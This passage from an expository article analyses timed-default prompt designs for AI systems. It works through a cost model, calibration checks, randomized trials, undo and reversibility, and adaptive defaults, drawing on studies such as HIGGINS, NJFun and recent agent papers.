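- *w* is the chance that a user accepts a wanted action in time.

The costs can be in any unit, such as seconds of the user's time, as long as they all use the same one. The timely correction rate is *u* for Default Accept and *w* for Default Reject.

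Under Default Accept, users who want the action do nothing and pay nothing. Those who don't want it either reject it in time, which costs *e*, or miss the window, which costs *a*. Default Reject works the other way round. Under No Default, everyone pays for answering and for the wait. The average cost per prompt is therefore:

Default Accept = (1 − *p*) × [(1 − *u*) × *a* + *u* × *e*]

Default Reject = *p* × [(1 − *w*) × *b* + *w* × *e*]

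No Default = *e* + *d*

The last formula assumes that every user eventually answers, and answers correctly.

The table applies the model to three cases like those in Lin and colleagues' survey. In all three, *p* is 0.6, *e* is 0.2, *u* is 0.5 and *w* is 0.9.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *d* | Default Accept | Default Reject | No Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 1.20 |
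| Wedding | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1.24 | 0.47 | 1.20 |
| Email | 10 | 3 | 0.05 | 2.04 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Default Accept costs least for the fireworks, Default Reject for the wedding and No Default for the email. These were also the most popular designs in the survey, but the match isn't evidence that the model is right, because the invented costs reflect the same scenarios.

At the wedding, Default Reject costs less only because people are much more likely to answer when they want the photo (90%) than when they don't (50%). The two errors are equally harmful and most of the prompts are correct, so if both rates were 70%, Default Accept would cost less (0.78, against 1.16 for Default Reject). How often people answer can therefore change which default is better, even if the harm of each error stays the same.

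The choice also depends on the system's confidence. Let *A* and *B* be the values in the square brackets for Default Accept and Default Reject. Default Accept is less harmful than Default Reject when *p* is above *A*/(*A* + *B*), which is 0.43 for the fireworks and 0.80 for the wedding. This threshold has the same form as Horvitz's threshold for acting, but it uses the average harm that remains after users make corrections.

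For the email, No Default costs only slightly less than Default Reject, and it would cost more if the cost of waiting rose from 0.05 to 0.09. But a *w* of 0.9 is probably too high for an offer the user wasn't expecting. If only half the people who wanted the email sent accepted in time, Default Reject would cost 0.96, and No Default would be clearly better.

The model omits the attention people give to prompts they read but don't answer. This affects all three designs about equally, so it matters more for deciding whether to ask at all than for choosing a default. The model also omits the countdown's delay under Default Accept.

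### Measuring costs in syllables

The closest published precedent is Skantze's model of HIGGINS, a Swedish speech system that guided pedestrians through a virtual city. HIGGINS located users from their descriptions of what they could see. When a detail was uncertain, the system could repeat it and carry on, as in Default Accept, or ask about it and drop it unless the user confirmed it, as in Default Reject.

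Skantze measured every cost as the number of syllables that the user and the system would have to speak. In a test with 16 people, the total number of syllables was the best predictor of satisfaction and explained 62% of its variation. Locating a user took 97 syllables on average.

Suppose HIGGINS recognises the user's words as "I can see a mailbox". A mailbox would rule out 78% of the possible locations, so acting on a misheard one adds about 76 syllables to the dialogue (78% of 97). Discarding one the user did mention adds about 56, because the user has to supply as much information in some other way. By Skantze's formulas, the system should discard the mailbox if its confidence is below 0.11, ask about it between 0.11 and 0.76, repeat it and carry on between 0.76 and 0.83, and accept it silently above 0.83. If the user mentions a two-storey building, which rules out only 12% of locations,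 asking about it never saves syllables overall. A misheard destination adds 262 syllables, so HIGGINS should nearly always ask about that.

Users failed to correct 82% of the wrong details that HIGGINS repeated (*u* = 0.18) and failed to confirm 33% of the correct ones it asked about (*w* = 0.67). At these rates, No Default would cost the least in the wedding example, at 1.20, narrowly below Default Reject at 1.27 and well below Default Accept at 1.98.

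Skantze suspects that many users didn't realise what the short prompts were for, so clearer wording might have raised both rates. He also warns that the estimates come from a system with hand-picked thresholds. Changing the thresholds changes the prompts users see, so the designer has to estimate everything again.

A designer can also estimate costs from the results of whole conversations. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, estimated the relative costs of misunderstandings and false rejections from recorded calls to a room booking system, then set a separate threshold for each stage of the conversation. According to Skantze, they measured each cost by how much the error reduced the chance of completing the task. This avoids choosing a unit such as syllables, but it counts a booking that succeeds after several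 irritating corrections the same as one that goes smoothly.

### Estimating false accepts from logs

A designer can get *p*, *u* and *w* from a log of prompts and answers, but only by also finding out what silent users wanted. Suppose a camera with Default Accept shows 1,000 prompts. Users reject 150 in time, so the camera takes 850 photos. Soon afterwards, the designer asks users about a random 100 of those photos, and they say they didn't want 12.

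If the same share applies to all 850, the camera took about 102 unwanted photos. If all 150 rejections were right, users stopped 150 of 252 unwanted photos, a timely correction rate of about 60%. If 20 of the rejections were mistakes by people who wanted the photo, the rate would be 56% (130 of 232).

The override rate, which is the share of defaults that users reject, is much easier to measure because it needs no follow-up. Here it is 15%. But very different systems can have the same override rate:

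| Unwanted photos per 1,000 prompts | Rejected in time | False accepts | Override rate | Timely correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 150 | 10 | 15% | 94% |
| 252 | 150 | 102 | 15% | 60% |
| 500 | 150 | 350 | 15% | 30% |

A falling override rate can be a bad sign. If the designer shortens the timer and rejections drop from 150 to 100, the system will seem to be making fewer mistakes. But if users still didn't want 252 of the photos, false accepts have risen from 102 to 152.

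The designer can't estimate *w* from a Default Accept log, so some prompts must also be run with Default Reject. Suppose users accept 600 of another 1,000 prompts in time, and a follow-up on 100 of the remaining 400 finds 37 photos that they wanted. The camera then missed about 148 wanted photos (37% of 400), and *w* is about 80% (600 of 748). At the wedding costs of 6 per false accept or false reject and 0.2 per answer, Default Accept would cost 642 per 1,000 prompts (102 × 6 + 150 × 0.2), and Default Reject would cost 1,008 (148 × 6 + 600 × 0.2).

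Default Accept's estimated cost is clearly lower, but the estimate comes from a sample of only 100 photos. Twelve unwanted photos in that sample are consistent with a true share of about 7% to 20%, or between 60 and 170 false accepts. At 170, Default Accept would cost 1,050, slightly more than the estimate for Default Reject, so the designer would need a larger follow-up sample before choosing.

Answers to the follow-up may be misleading, because people who reply may differ from those who don't, and someone who likes how a photo turned out may say they wanted it all along. Deletions are easier to collect, and a photo that the user deletes within a minute was probably unwanted. But many people never delete anything, so a photo that stays on the device may still have been a false accept.

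### Checking the system's confidence

The follow-up answers can also show whether the system's confidence is calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The designer groups predictions by confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 prompts.

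| Confidence | Prompts | Share of photos wanted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 45% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 70% | 0.20 |

The calibration error is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.10. This is an average, and the error is largest at 0.9, where the system is most likely to act without asking. If the system never asks at that level, responses to prompts can't show this error, so the follow-up has to include actions the system took without a prompt.

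A system can have a low calibration error and still be unable to tell wanted photos from unwanted ones. In this example, users wanted 56% of the photos, so a system that reported 0.56 every time would have a calibration error of zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about constant predictions. A designer should therefore also check the ranking, for instance by measuring how often a wanted photo gets a higher score than an unwanted one.

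With a language model, the designer also has to choose which kind of confidence to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states when asked, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A good result for one of these doesn't justify a threshold that uses another.

An agent's stated confidence can be badly wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested agents on simulated shopping, household and web tasks. GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks, with calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. Some of this error may come from how it was measured, because the agent rated whether its last action would help, while Matsnev compared that rating with whether the whole task succeeded.

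Agents can also confuse doubt about what the user wants with doubt about how to do it. Matsnev therefore had agents report the two separately and ask for clarification when doubt about the request reached a threshold. On shopping and household tasks where half the requests lacked a detail, this made agents better at choosing when to ask. But average task success was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest method, apparently because the extra reporting distracted the agents slightly.

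The same threshold also had very different effects on different models. At 0.75, GPT-5.1 asked about only 4% of the incomplete household requests, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked about 98%. A designer who switches models therefore can't assume that the old threshold will still work.

Miscalibration is often easy to correct if the designer has some cases with known answers. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, asked a model how confident it was about questions on obscure facts. They used a separate set of questions to fit a curve that converted each stated confidence into the share of answers that were right. This reduced the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The curve never reverses the order of two predictions, so it can correct exaggerated confidence but can't fix a model that is often more confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

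Ding and colleagues then gave agents the corrected probabilities and the cost of looking something up or running a test. These agents made better decisions about when to gather more information than agents that had to estimate the probabilities themselves. This supports estimating *p* separately from choosing what to do with it, as the cost model does.

### Comparing designs at random

Even with good estimates, the model can leave out something important, such as people misreading a prompt. The most direct test is to give people different designs at random, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. In Danieli and Gerbino's trials, other things varied too.

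In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) improved NJFun, a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. NJFun had to choose whether to confirm what it had recognised or carry on, and whether to ask open or narrow questions. It had two reasonable options in each of 42 situations, and chose between them at random during 311 calls made by 54 people. Singh and colleagues used these calls to estimate which option led to more completed tasks in each situation.

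They then tested the resulting policy on 21 new people, who made 124 calls. The completion rate rose from 52% to 64%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). On each person's last four tasks, the rate rose from 46% to 69%. On the first two, when callers were new to the service, the rate fell from 66% to 55%, though this drop could be due to chance. Callers' ratings didn't change significantly, so a survey would not have shown the improvement.

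Random choices also let researchers evaluate policies they never ran, using the calls that happened to follow those policies. For example, among calls where NJFun asked open questions, 7 of 11 succeeded when it always confirmed and 6 of 15 when it never did, though these samples are tiny. The learned policy succeeded in 10 of the 12 random calls that matched it (83%), well above the 64% it achieved in the real test. Some of that gap is expected, because Singh and colleagues chose the policy for doing well in those same calls. A designer who picks the best of many options from a log should therefore test that option on new users.

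A trial of timed defaults should probably keep each person on one design for days or weeks. If the default changed from one prompt to the next, people couldn't learn what happens when they don't answer, and the confusion would cause errors that wouldn't occur in normal use of either design. Random assignment is unsuitable where an error could be serious. Singh and colleagues allowed only options that would make sense to a caller. Similarly, a designer could test defaults on photos but not on bank transfers.

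The trial also has to be large enough to detect a difference between the defaults. If one default leads to errors in 10% of prompts and another in 15%, the designer needs to know what users wanted in about 680 prompts for each default to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial needs more prompts if many of them come from the same people. The designer should decide how much weight to give each kind of error before seeing the results, because it is easy to choose weights afterwards that favour either default.

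### Making actions easier to reverse

An undo option lowers *a* and so favours Default Accept, but it has to be very reliable if the original harm is large. Suppose users of the email application could notice and undo 80% of unwanted emails at a cost of 0.2 each. The average cost of a false accept would fall from 10 to 2.16, and the cost of Default Accept would fall from 2.04 to 0.47 per prompt, which is still more than either alternative.

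Actions that seem reversible often aren't. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

- The system has a full record of how things were before.
- The user can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

An unwanted wedding photo no longer meets the last condition once the guests have heard the shutter. Edits to files can also be hard to undo. In tests where someone else edited a document after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to resolve overlapping edits.

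Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools used by AI agents into five classes by reversibility. The least reversible class has 115 tools, more than half of the 203 that do more than read information. These labels are provisional. When Sufi reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were stricter.

The classes also didn't reduce the number of approval requests. In recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs, a system based on the classes would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. The class-based system caught the harmful action in all 29 attacks that could be analysed, while the simpler rule caught it in 18. The class-based system caught the other 11 only because it treated web page visits as a possible way to leak data.

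Few agents can currently undo much of what they do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll back a mistake. Even fewer included a way to undo outside effects, such as a payment.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that chooses its default from a reversibility score. The system repairs failing computer services and acts alone if the score is at least 0.6. Otherwise it asks a person. The score is:

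1 − (services affected ÷ most affected by any option) × (1 − reversibility)

Restoring an earlier configuration has a reversibility of 0.9, while restarting a service has only 0.1. In this example, the number of services affected stands in for the paper's broader estimate of how far the damage could spread. If a restart would affect 30 services and no other option would affect more, its score is 0.10 and the system asks. But if another option would affect 100 services, the same restart scores 0.73 and the system goes ahead. The restart is no safer than before, so it would be better to compare it with a fixed maximum than with the largest number among the current options.

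### Defaults that adapt to the situation or the user

The design that costs least in the model differs between the fireworks and wedding cases, so a single fixed default will often be wrong. Lin and colleagues call for configurable mediation. The system could adjust the default itself, or the user could set it.

Evidence from tools that give advice suggests that the best setting depends on the user. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, had 47 people correct texts with two versions of a spell-checker. One version highlighted more words than the other, but both versions made the same total number of errors. On easy texts, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the version that highlighted more words, while the weaker editors did better with the version that highlighted fewer. On difficult texts,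 the weaker editors did better with more highlights, and the version made little difference to the better editors. Some of these patterns were statistically significant only with certain measures of ability, so the details are less certain than the general finding.

Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 58 volunteers to judge from videos whether blood was flowing or stalled in the vessels of mouse brains. They tested three versions of an AI assistant, all 75% accurate. One gave more false alarms, one missed more stalls, and one balanced the two errors. Among volunteers of medium skill, average accuracy rose from 70% to 80% with the version that gave more false alarms. It rose by about four percentage points with the other two, an increase that could have been due to chance. The least skilled volunteers improved with all three versions, and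 the most skilled did equally well with or without help.

Inkpen and colleagues explain that the volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels, so they could reject a false alarm more easily than notice a missed stall. The group that gained most had only eight people, but the explanation fits the cost model, in which a default costs less if users are good at catching its errors.

Users who choose their own setting may not choose well. In the spell-checker study, the 35 people who had a preference weren't significantly more likely to prefer the version that had helped them more. Gadala and colleagues also review earlier studies of adjustable thresholds. In one, people generally moved the threshold in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In another, they moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time. In a third, people who chose their own settings made less accurate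 decisions than people with fixed settings.

People may still like having the choice, as they liked the slider on Kocielnik and colleagues' scheduling assistant. Users and the system could each supply part of the cost model. Users know how much an unwanted photo would bother them compared with a missed one, so they could set the ratio of *a* to *b*. They can't easily tell how often they miss prompts, so the system could estimate *p*, *u* and *w* from its logs and follow-up questions. The settings could include the question "How many missed photos would be as bad as one unwanted photo?" and the software could work out the default from the answer.

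A default that adapts by itself also makes it harder for people to know what ignoring a prompt will do. A wearer who has learned at a fireworks display that ignoring the prompt produces a photo may expect the same at a wedding the next day, and will lose the picture if the glasses have switched to Default Reject. The system could reduce this risk by changing the default only between events, announcing the change, and letting the wearer change it back.
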